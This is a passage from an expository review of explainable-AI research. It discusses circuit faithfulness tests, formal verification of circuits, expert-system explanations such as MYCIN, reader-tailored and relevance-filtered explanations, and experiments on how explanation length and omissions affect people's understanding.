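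*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit for learning from examples in the prompt. The heads the researchers first named did no better by themselves than a random set of the same size. With 12 more heads, for a total of 79, the circuit kept about 60% of the network's preference for the right answer. Removing some of the remaining heads improved performance, because on balance they reduced that preference. A complete explanation would have to include these heads too.

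Some behaviors don't seem to have a small circuit. *Failure by Interference* (2025) counted how many attention heads various models needed to recover at least 90% of their performance at closing brackets. It counted a head separately at each position in the text and kept all the other components. GPT-2 small needed one head for a single bracket but 1,264 for three. The larger GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 for two, while the more recent Llama2-7b needed only 24 for two and 50 for three. An explanation that listed all 8,179 heads would be no easier to use than the network itself.

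*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three strict tests to six published circuits. The tests examined whether the circuit and the full network were equally likely to outperform each other on a random example, whether removing the circuit removed all the information relevant to the task, and whether every connection in the circuit mattered.

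| Circuit | As good as the network | Nothing relevant left outside | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing program documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four circuits from trained networks were still far better than random selections of parts. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections from two of them with little effect. The Mary-and-John circuit passed Wang and colleagues' test of minimality but failed Shi and colleagues' test, partly because the tests differ. Shi and colleagues remove a connection from an otherwise intact circuit, which makes a backup look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues can first remove the parts it backs up.

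A circuit found for a general task may also explain one particular answer poorly. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for a separate circuit for each prompt, then tests it by running the circuit alone and by running the rest of the network without it. The rest of the network performed about as badly as a random selection of parts, which suggests these circuits contained information the model needed for its answer.

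### Scores depend on how researchers switch off the rest

To run a circuit by itself, researchers have to replace the parts outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested the Mary-and-John circuit with different replacements in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). The original researchers had replaced the outputs of whole heads with average values. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, while still treating each position in the sentence separately, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a bigger advantage over the wrong one than the whole network did. Using values from another sentence instead of averages lowered the scores.

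The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the gap over all the sentences and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a much higher score. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the network on average and still be a poor explanation of many single answers, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain one decision.

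A circuit's faithfulness also depends on the kind of sentence it is tested on. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit scored 0.07 for faithfulness on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

Miller and colleagues trace part of the problem to an ambiguity about what task the circuit has to do. If we set the parts outside the circuit to zero, they lose all their information, including the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the parts that work that out. If we instead replace the outside parts with their averages over similar sentences, they still supply that information, and the circuit only has to choose between the names.

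The best circuit for a task is undefined until researchers specify how they will switch off everything else. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries information the network needs about each character's position, and this information is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's values with those from another input preserves this information, so the circuit can leave the connection out, but replacing them with zeros removes the information, so the connection has to stay in. Three automatic search methods appeared to make mistakes on this network, but they found exactly the right circuit when the researchers judged them by the same kind of replacement used in the search. Shapley values are likewise undefined until researchers specify how to handle absent features.

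### Circuits with a proof

Most circuit tests use a limited number of examples, so a circuit that passes may still fail on an input nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the verifiers described earlier to prove that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous range of inputs:

∀z ∈ Z: ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

Here f_G(z) is the network's output for input z, f_C(z) is the circuit's output with the network's other parts fixed at chosen values, Z is the range of inputs, and δ is the largest difference allowed. The researchers place a copy of the circuit beside the network, give both the same input and use the verifier to calculate how far apart their outputs can get.

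They used networks that process images to compare this method with one that tests only sampled inputs. The parts are single neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the rest.

| Images | Parts in circuit, sampling | Sampled circuits that held over the whole range | Parts in circuit, proof | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
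| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than half a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the range. The proven circuits held throughout the range and were only slightly larger, so the main drawback of proving a circuit was the extra time it took.

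A second guarantee addresses the problem that Miller and colleagues found. Hadad and colleagues prove that the circuit keeps working for every set of values the parts outside it could take over a range of inputs, instead of replacing those values with zeros or averages. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zeros met this standard, as did between 33% and 63% of those found with averages. Somebody still has to choose the range, but the result no longer depends on one arbitrary replacement.

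They also show why it can be hard to tell whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. Removing one item at a time is enough to find unnecessary facts about an input, but not always unnecessary parts of a circuit. For example, a circuit might have one part that computes the right answer and two others that add the same irrelevant signal, so that the two additions cancel each other out. Removing either of these two spoils the output, so both look essential, but removing both leaves the output correct.

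Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the problem disappears when a circuit has both guarantees and the range for the outside parts includes the range for the inputs. Greedy deletion then finds a subset-minimal circuit. The duality between sufficient and contrastive sets also holds for circuits, with "blocking sets" of parts replacing contrastive sets, and the researchers use it to search for the smallest circuit.

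Current verifiers cannot handle the largest language models, and the networks in these experiments are small. The guarantees also show only that a circuit is enough, not that it includes everything the network could use. If a network has two identical circuits, one of them is enough to satisfy the first guarantee. If an engineer switched off that circuit to stop an unwanted behavior, the other could keep producing it.

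## Include what the reader needs

Most of the proposals so far start from the model, but other researchers start from the reader and treat explaining as a form of communication. In their view, the model alone can't determine what an explanation should include, because that also depends on who is reading, what they know and what they want to do.

The applicant who expects a pay cut already knows that they have a high income and no past default, but not how many points each fact earns or how many the lender requires. "Your income earned 3 of your 8 points, and you needed 5" answers their question, because it shows that they would still qualify after the cut. A new employee who knows the points table but hasn't seen the application needs only the applicant's facts.

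### Doctors and the chain of rules

This view grew out of work on expert systems. Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. It used if-then rules, such as that if a bacterium is round and its Gram stain, a standard laboratory test, is negative, then it is probably *Neisseria*. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, the system's explanations began as a debugging command that displayed the rule in use.

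Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe a later version in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. When the program requested a fact, such as whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The screen showed the rule that needed the answer, the conditions already established and the conclusion the rule would support. If the doctor typed WHY again, the program moved one step up the chain and showed the rule that needed that conclusion. Typing HOW moved down the chain to the rules or doctor's answers that had established a fact.

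Such a trace is highly faithful because it consists of the rules the program actually applied. But *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) lists four problems with early traces of this kind. They followed the structure of the program's knowledge, which often made them hard to understand. They were verbose because they included internal arithmetic and repeated a deduction each time it occurred. They gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview, and they ignored what the user already knew.

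Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* gives an example from a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program's explanation of how it had adjusted for one patient's thyroid condition included the steps of adding the condition to two internal lists and removing it from another. Swartout thought these record-keeping steps were more likely to confuse a doctor than to help. The most important fact, that the program was going to reduce the dose, appeared only as a "factor of reduction" of 0.67.

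Traces also left out things that readers needed. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, notes that this rule is baffling unless the reader knows that the drug discolors young children's teeth. MYCIN's developers had not included that fact because the program could apply the rule correctly without it, so even an explanation containing everything the program used would have omitted the reason for the rule.

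### Leaving out what the reader already knows

BLAH, a program Weiner described in 1980, was one of the first to choose content according to the reader's knowledge. Gilbert explains that it kept a "user's view" of its knowledge alongside its own view. It started with the full chain of rules and deleted the statements and deductions that the user was assumed to know. It then broke a complex explanation into smaller ones and put them into English. Southwick adds that BLAH could cut the chain off at a chosen depth.

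Leaving out facts the reader already knows helps only if the explainer is right about what the reader knows. Gilbert imagines a conclusion that follows from four facts, A, B, C and D. The explainer thinks the listener knows A, B and C, and so mentions only D, but the listener already knows D and doesn't know A. The explanation is true and very short, but it repeats D and omits A, the fact the listener was missing.

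Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, used a graded measure of the reader's knowledge. Their program could explain how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones, a chain of eight concepts. The developers gave each concept a score for complexity and another for importance, and users rated their own expertise, E, from 1 to 10. The program included a concept if

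E ≤ complexity ≤ E + 2, or importance ≥ E + 2

It also always included the first and last concepts, so that the explanation connected the cause to the effect.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Included at expertise 3 | Included at expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signaling molecule) | 9 | 1 | No | No |
| More active bone-dissolving cells | 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
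| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

The less expert reader learns only that the glands raise calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. The more expert reader gets three further steps. Under the complexity rule, high blood calcium is too simple for the more expert reader, but it stays in because it is so important. A user could ask for more, which raised the upper limit on complexity by two points.

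Wallis and Shortliffe suggest rating a user's knowledge of each subject separately, because a single number cannot describe a doctor who knows a great deal about kidneys and little about bones. Gilbert is more skeptical of user models, the descriptions of a reader that such programs rely on. He argues that using a program normally reveals too little about a person to place them in more than a few crude categories, such as novice or expert. Models that try to infer a user's plans have the further problem that people often don't have well-defined plans.

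Gilbert prefers dialogue, where the explainer can start by assuming the listener knows everything necessary and let them ask about anything they don't. This saves effort, but it depends on listeners noticing what they are missing.

### Choosing content to achieve a goal

The programs above begin with a full chain of reasoning and shorten it. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) describes a planner that begins with the explanation's goal and adds only what that goal requires. One of its uses was in a program that suggested improvements to Lisp code.

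In their example, the program recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. Both commands store a value, and in this case either one would work. The planner builds the explanation as follows:

1. Its goal is for the programmer to make the replacement, so it plans a recommendation and an argument for it.
2. For the argument, it uses an aim that it assumes the programmer shares, which is to make the code easier to maintain.
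3. The program has information about many differences between the commands. The planner selects the one relevant to maintenance, which is how generally each can be used.
4. It plans a contrast: SETQ can store a value only in a simple variable, while SETF can store one in any "generalized variable".
5. The user model indicates that this programmer doesn't know the term "generalized variable", so the planner adds a definition.

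A programmer who knew the term would get a shorter explanation. The planner also records each plan, including the alternatives it could have chosen, so that it can interpret follow-up questions and avoid repeating itself. Moore and Paris describe how the planner works but do not report whether programmers found its explanations useful.

### Rules of conversation

Moore and Paris's planner includes a fact if it serves the goal and the reader does not already know it. These tests resemble two of the maxims in the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 account of how people cooperate in conversation. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation requires, but no more. The maxim of relation is to be relevant.

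Miller's review describes how Hilton, the psychologist who drew the diagram of the car accident, extended these maxims to explanation. Hilton separates working out the causes of an event from explaining them to somebody. Explaining is a conversation, so Grice's maxims apply. The explainer should choose causes that are relevant to the question and leave out those the listener already knows. So when people use criteria such as abnormality to select causes, they are selecting them for a particular listener.

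The maxims also affect how people interpret omissions. Gilbert notes that listeners assume a speaker has mentioned everything the speaker considers relevant. According to Southwick, listeners who expect to hear something and don't may conclude that it is false. If the lender tells an applicant about the points for income, credit record and job, the applicant may reasonably infer that owning a home earned no points.

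Relevance can require adding information as well as removing it. Southwick cites Joshi and Webber's example of a student who asks whether they can drop a course. If the answer is no but the student could audit the course instead, a cooperative adviser would mention that option too.

### Learning what readers find relevant

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to learn what a reader considers relevant from a small sample of that reader's choices. They trained BERT, a language model, to label movie reviews positive or negative, using only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. It was right 85.2% of the time. Each explanation highlighted the ten words with the highest weights from LIME, the attribution method mentioned earlier, using blue for words that counted towards a positive label and red for those that counted towards a negative one.

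The filter worked like this:

1. A program selected ten reviews containing words that mattered in many other reviews.
2. People read the ten reviews and gave their views on the words. In the "open-ended" version, they wrote down the words they considered important. In the "critique" version, they agreed or disagreed with each word that LIME had highlighted.
3. The words a person chose became examples of relevant words, and an equal number of randomly selected other words became examples of irrelevant ones.
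4. A simple model learned to tell the two groups apart.
5. For each new review, that model predicted which of LIME's ten words the person would consider irrelevant, and the screen showed those words in gray.

The simple model was a logistic regression, which estimates

P(relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

Here v is a list of 100 numbers representing a word, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Words with similar uses have similar numbers, so someone who chooses "excellent" will probably also see "superb" highlighted. After training on only about 100 examples, the model could therefore make predictions about words the person had never rated.

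### Filtering with people's own choices

In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the AI's help. One group saw all the highlights. The other two first gave open-ended or critique input, and then saw highlights filtered to match it. Half of the reviews were ones the AI got wrong, to test whether people would notice its mistakes.

The filters had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong), and the open-ended group tended to do worst on both. But people in both filtered groups found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, although the improvement in perceived understanding was only borderline significant for the open-ended group. Both groups also found the task more mentally demanding, probably because they had to provide input.

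Lai and colleagues found two likely reasons why accuracy didn't improve. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews, and the mistakes were concentrated in two of them. The open-ended input was also poor. People suggested an average of 11 different words, compared with 52 in the critique group, and the ten most common were all positive or neutral. Filters trained on such lists often grayed out useful words, including "best".

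### Filtering with other people's choices

The second experiment had 161 participants, none of whom gave input. About half judged the original 20 reviews, and the rest judged randomly chosen reviews, with the AI again wrong half the time. In both groups, some people saw all the highlights and others saw filtered ones. A single filter, trained on the majority view of the earlier critique group, produced all the filtered highlights.

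| Result with randomly chosen reviews | All highlights | Filtered highlights |
|---|---|---|
| People judged the review correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| People agreed with the AI | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| People agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Highlighted words supporting the right answer when the AI was wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |
| Highlighted words supporting the right answer when the AI was right | 77.7% | 79.2% |

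The differences in accuracy, agreement and over-reliance were all statistically significant. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people agreed with it about 94% of the time if they saw all the highlights and about 95% if they saw filtered ones. Almost all the improvement therefore came from people catching more of the AI's mistakes, and they did not become more suspicious of its correct answers.

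The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because this AI is normally right 85% of the time rather than 50% as in the experiment. If people responded to its right and wrong answers the same way, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. The result also comes from only about 80 people. With the original 20 reviews, filtering again failed to improve accuracy, and the results were if anything slightly worse. Neither experiment included people working without the AI, so we can't tell whether people would have done better alone.

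The two experiments help separate the effect of filtering from the effect of giving one's own input. People felt they understood the AI better in both, so Lai and colleagues attribute that benefit to the filtered highlights. Only people who had given their own input found the AI more useful, and only they found the task more demanding. They also worked slightly faster, though not significantly, perhaps because they had already practiced on ten reviews. Lai and colleagues suggest that people valued having some control over the AI.

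This comparison is indirect, because no group gave input and then saw unfiltered highlights. Still, the results suggest that a panel can provide the input for a task like this one, so that each reader doesn't have to. A panel may not work for questions whose answers differ from person to person, such as which changes a loan applicant could make.

### What a relevance filter can hide

A filter based on what people find relevant could hide the feature that reveals a fault in the model. For example, a filter that had learned from loan officers who thought home ownership irrelevant to repaying a loan would remove it from the explanation. This could mislead the auditor who wanted to know whether our lender considers home ownership.

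In Lai and colleagues' study, filtering out the odd words made people better at noticing the AI's mistakes, which seems at first to contradict this objection. In one positive review that the AI had labelled negative, the highlights included "this" and "to" as signs of a negative opinion, which made the AI's answer look better supported than it was. The critique-based filter grayed out these words, so a larger share of the remaining highlights pointed to the right answer.

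However, the filter left the gray words visible on the screen. Lai and colleagues chose this design partly to preserve information about how the AI worked, and they suggest that the gray words may have drawn attention to the AI's mistakes. To test the objection, researchers would need to compare graying words out with removing them.

The participants were also judging movie reviews, which most people can do well, rather than judging the AI. Someone deciding whether to trust the AI with other reviews would want to know that it had relied on "this" and "to". A relevance filter also depends on the quality of the judgments it learns from. Even the critique-based filters often grayed out "not" and "bad", and Lai and colleagues caution that the benefits may disappear when the people providing input know little about the task.

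The improvement in understanding is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from a single question about whether people felt they understood how the AI made predictions. With the original 20 reviews, filtering raised this rating without making people better at noticing mistakes. An explanation that emphasizes a model's sensible reasons may make the model seem easier to understand than it is.

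The same method could instead emphasize features the reader finds strange. Lai and colleagues suggest asking engineers which features a model should not use, then highlighting any that it does. For loan applicants, they suggest asking which features people could change. They have not tested either idea, but both show that the objection applies to filtering by relevance, not to every way of fitting an explanation to its reader. An explanation for an auditor should include the odd features because the auditor's job is to find them. It is harder to decide whether to include them for a reader who trusts the model and so has no reason to ask for them.

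### Explanations written by language models

Language models make it much easier to adapt an explanation to a reader. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose using these models to write explanations that suit a person's background and draw on knowledge of their field. They interviewed six AI experts and six nursing staff in Germany with different qualifications and language backgrounds. They derived ten design principles from the interviews and earlier research, and illustrated them with five screen mockups. Interviews and mockups can show what people want from an explanation, but not whether it would improve their decisions.

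Meske and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends changing the dose of a medicine. A standard attribution might give 0.12 for the patient's age, −0.08 for blood pressure and 0.15 for kidney function. But they argue that a practitioner needs to know why the change makes medical sense, which requires knowledge of the patient and of established treatment. They therefore want explanations that put the reader's understanding ahead of details about the algorithm, whether used alone or alongside a conventional explanation.

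However, a language model could give a good medical reason for a recommendation that the program had reached in some other way. Meske and colleagues recognize that keeping such explanations faithful is a problem. Southwick warned in 1991 that an explanation can leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them the information they would need to refute it. A nurse could find the medical reasoning sound and still not discover that the program had based the dose on something irrelevant, such as the patient's ward.

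## Do shorter explanations help people understand a model?

Experiments partly support many developers' assumption that people understand a model better when its explanation is shorter. People get through short explanations faster and rate them as easier to use. They also predict a model's output better when the model uses few features and they can see how it works. It is less clear whether shorter explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. An explanation can also be too short, because people tend to guess the information they want when it is missing.

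### What extra lines and new concepts cost

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how different kinds of complexity affect people's use of an explanation. They invented a program that recommends meals to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw some facts about an alien, a recommended meal and a list of rules describing the alien's tastes, and had to check whether the meal fit the rules. A parallel version of the program recommended medicines. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of the 452 who did well enough on practice questions.

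One experiment varied the number of lines (2, 6 or 10). A second introduced one to five new concepts, for example by defining "windy" as an alien who is coughing or checking the news, then using that word in a later rule. The third repeated the same conditions up to five times.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran similar experiments with two more tasks. In one, people worked out a suitable recommendation from the rules. In the other, they decided whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept 367. The table shows regression estimates of how many seconds each change to the explanation added to the time taken to answer correctly.

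| Change to the explanation | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Naming concepts instead of writing out their meaning | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added about half a minute in 2018 but less than ten seconds in 2019. In every version, a new concept added more time than an extra line. This comparison is not quite fair, because participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra lines. Some of the time the concepts added probably came from the extra steps.

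The last row shows that people were faster when the rules spelled out "coughing or checking the news" each time. This surprised the researchers, who had expected naming the concept to save time. A lender might make the same mistake by writing "Band B applicants need a guarantor" and defining Band B elsewhere in the letter.

People also liked complex explanations less. In the 2018 study, each extra line lowered their rating of the explanation by nearly 0.2 points out of 10, so a ten-line explanation scored about 1.4 points lower than a two-line one. In the 2019 study, people rated the task as harder when explanations were longer or introduced new concepts.

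The effect on accuracy was less clear. In 2018, people tended to make more mistakes with longer explanations, but the effect was statistically significant only for medicines. In the medicine version, people made fewer mistakes with more new concepts, perhaps because they had to concentrate harder. The paper describes its accuracy figures as logistic regression weights, but the reported significance levels make sense only if the figures are changes in the share of correct answers. On that reading, people checking medicines were right about 14 percentage points less often with ten lines than with two. In 2019, neither length nor any other change to the explanation significantly affected accuracy.

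Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could make up for a harder explanation by taking longer. When Lage and colleagues tried a time limit in pilot studies, accuracy was much lower. Somebody skimming a letter from a lender may therefore misunderstand an explanation that only slowed these participants by a few seconds.

Every explanation in these experiments contained all the rules needed for the answer, whatever its length. The results show how reading more than necessary burdens people, but not what happens when a short explanation leaves out something useful.

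### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simpler models help people make better use of predictions. Across its experiments, 3,800 participants saw functionally identical models that estimate housing prices. The models used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see how the model calculated its estimate.

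People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following the model when that would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The finding about mistakes comes from comparing people who saw the model's workings with people who did not. It suggests that information can make mistakes harder to notice, but it doesn't show that cutting eight features to two would help people catch them. It does show that being able to predict a model's decision is different from being able to judge it. A loan officer with the points table can work out that our applicant will be approved. To notice that the approval is a mistake, for example because the high income is about to end, the officer has to think about the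 applicant, and checking the sum may distract from that.

Other evidence suggests that shorter explanations can make people less likely to accept wrong answers. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan of systems that help doctors make decisions. Very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

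Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to judge which of two models was more accurate. Both models estimated prices for Airbnb listings in New York, but one was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Each participant made ten comparisons. For each comparison, they saw a bar chart of each model's most important features, with 1 to 19 features per chart.

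The number of features had no detectable effect on whether people chose the better model (estimated effect 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). Dinu and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that being able to predict a model's output is a good proxy for understanding the model more generally.

However, the charts may have helped people too little for their length to matter. People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with charts from SHAP, the attribution method based on Shapley values, and 54.8% with charts of random numbers. They did no better with charts from two simpler methods than with random ones.

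### When a passage is too short

In the movie review experiment described earlier, Shen and colleagues found that rationales containing 10% of a review helped people no more than random words did. The 110 participants also saw longer rationales, containing up to 50% of a review. The table shows the results for negative reviews. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of people's "negative" guesses that were right with the share of negative reviews they identified.

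| Share of the review shown | Model's rationale | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The rationales became clearly more useful than random words only when they contained around 30% of a review's text. Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of showing more text starts to level off at about 40%, whereas most earlier studies of the same reviews had used rationales of 10–30%. Exactly where it levels off is uncertain, because the score for positive reviews still rose from 0.81 to 0.85 between 40% and 50%, and the researchers did not test longer passages. They also trained a separate model for each length, so the passages may have differed in more than their length.

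The shortest rationales were probably no worse than random words, since people's accuracy with the two differed by only two percentage points. The paper reports a statistically significant difference between the two groups, but the test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right.

A short passage can mislead by leaving out context. Shen and colleagues describe a rationale that relied on the adjective "life-affirming", which sounds positive but did not reflect the reviewer's opinion. A method that chooses words one at a time can keep a phrase like this and drop the "not" in front of it. The model may still give the right label, since it has learned which words tend to go with which labels, but a person needs the "not" to understand what the reviewer meant.

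### Revealing detail in steps

One way to avoid choosing a single length is progressive disclosure, showing a little information first and more when the user asks for it. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) traces the idea back to the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and proposes using it for AI explanations. For example, a program could show a patient's predicted risk with a short explanation and then, on request, show similar patients and their outcomes. The paper argues that people explain things to each other in much the same way, giving more detail when the situation calls for it.

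In the loan example, the first screen might show that a high income and no past default guaranteed approval. A second screen could show the points for all four facts and the pass mark. The applicant who expects a pay cut would open the second screen, and somebody who only wanted a quick reason could stop at the first.

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested progressive disclosure with 32 participants. The explanations described the data used to train an AI system, rather than the reasons for a single decision. Participants read either a summary or a detailed version, with or without progressive disclosure, and then assessed the system.

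The detailed explanations required more mental effort, but participants preferred them. They also made participants trust the system more, consider it fairer and feel they understood it better. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

A project page for the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), gives a more favorable account of progressive disclosure. According to the page, revealing details in steps produced the best critiques of the AI system and took no more effort than a summary, but people preferred the summaries. The published paper contradicts the claims about effort and preference, so the claim about critiques needs better support before designers rely on it. If each person saw only one of the four versions, as the project page states, only about eight people saw each version.

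Critiques are also a weak test of understanding. Anik and Bunt point out in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026) that participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information, which made their critiques hard to score. A person can also list plausible strengths and weaknesses of a system without understanding it deeply.

Anik and Bunt are also cautious about the benefits of detail. Participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others, perhaps to support their first impressions. They may have overestimated their understanding, especially as longer text can raise confidence without improving comprehension. But the extra effort was moderate, averaging 3.5 on a 7-point scale, and the summaries sometimes left people uncertain. The study supports offering detail, but it doesn't show that people who like the detail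 have understood it.

### What readers infer from an omission

People often don't notice that an explanation leaves something out. Suppose an applicant has a steady job and a home but a low income and a past default, and so scores 3 points. The lender refuses the loan and tells them they would have got it with a clean record. This is true, but the applicant may conclude that the default mattered more than the low income, even though a high income is worth 3 points and a clean record only 2.

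Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), tested for this kind of mistake with 200 people. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a disease:

- a chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, as either an equation or a decision tree

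For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. For example, the importance chart could show that glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because it gave the size of each feature's influence without its direction.

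The chart and the map were the easiest to understand but also led to the most unjustified conclusions. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't tell. The researchers used simple models and accurate explanations, so the misunderstandings did not come from false information.

The study shows that an explanation can produce good scores on an ordinary comprehension test and still give people false beliefs about the model. It doesn't show that shorter explanations mislead people more, because the four kinds differed in content and format as well as length. Each participant also judged only one unanswerable statement per explanation, and some statements may have been more tempting than others.

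An obvious remedy is to add the missing information. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, argue that listing everything an explanation omits would overwhelm people, and propose pairing it with a second explanation chosen to prevent likely mistakes. They describe what the second explanation adds as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

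Here H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, X. A good pair overlaps enough for people to see the connection, but not so much that the second repeats the first. In the loan example, the points table would pair well with the counterfactual because it would show that income was worth more than a clean record. The formula is more of a guide than a measurement, because the researchers suggest several ways to estimate H, such as counting features or new concepts, but don't choose one.

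Later interviews suggest that a second explanation is often not enough. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi showed nine people without machine learning training three explanations of why an AI system gave a credit card customer a low score. The researchers asked participants which features mattered most, whether a particular value helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the customer could change to raise the score. No single explanation could answer all four questions, but participants rarely concluded that the information was missing.

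| Explanation | What it showed | A common mistaken conclusion | People who drew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How each of the customer's current values affected the score | A feature's current effect shows what would happen if its value changed | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest changes that would reach a higher score | The features that need to change mattered most to the current score | 7 of 9 |
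| A curve for each feature | How the score would change if only that feature changed | The size or shape of a curve shows how important the feature was | 9 of 9 |

The researchers then showed all three explanations side by side, which together answered every question. Many participants kept using the one they found most intuitive. They treated another explanation as confirmation when it seemed to agree with their mistaken conclusion, and some ignored it when it conflicted. A chatbot that answered questions by supplying the relevant explanation did not reliably correct them either. One participant read how important each feature was and still thought that the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones.

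Nine interviews are too few to show how common these mistakes are, but they do show how people come to make them. The participants had made a wrong assumption about what the explanation meant, and giving them more information did not correct it.

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that deals with the assumption first. When a user asks something the current explanation can't answer, the chatbot says so, explains why and then gives an explanation that can. It mentions only the limitation that matters for that question, instead of listing them all at the start. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognizing unsupported conclusions, both for attributions and for the curves.

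One extra sentence might do much to prevent the refused applicant from misreading the explanation: "A clean record would have been enough, but this does not mean that your default counted more than your income." This makes the explanation slightly longer without adding any detail about how the lender scored the application. But a lender that sends letters can't wait for applicants to ask questions, so it would have to work out in advance how they are likely to misread the explanation.

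### Why the results differ

The value of extra content depends largely on whether people need it for the task. In the alien experiments, extra lines mostly gave people more to search through, which slowed them down. In the movie experiment, extra words gave people context they needed to guess the sentiment. The music recommender study tested people's understanding of how the whole program worked, and those with the fullest explanations did best. These findings are compatible because each experiment measured a different kind of success.

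Comfort ratings depend partly on the circumstances of the study. Lage and colleagues note that online workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, which gives them a reason to dislike long explanations. Anik and Bunt's participants read explanations to assess an AI system and then discussed them in interviews, so they had more reason to value detail. Loan applicants could resemble either group, depending on whether they plan to challenge the decision.

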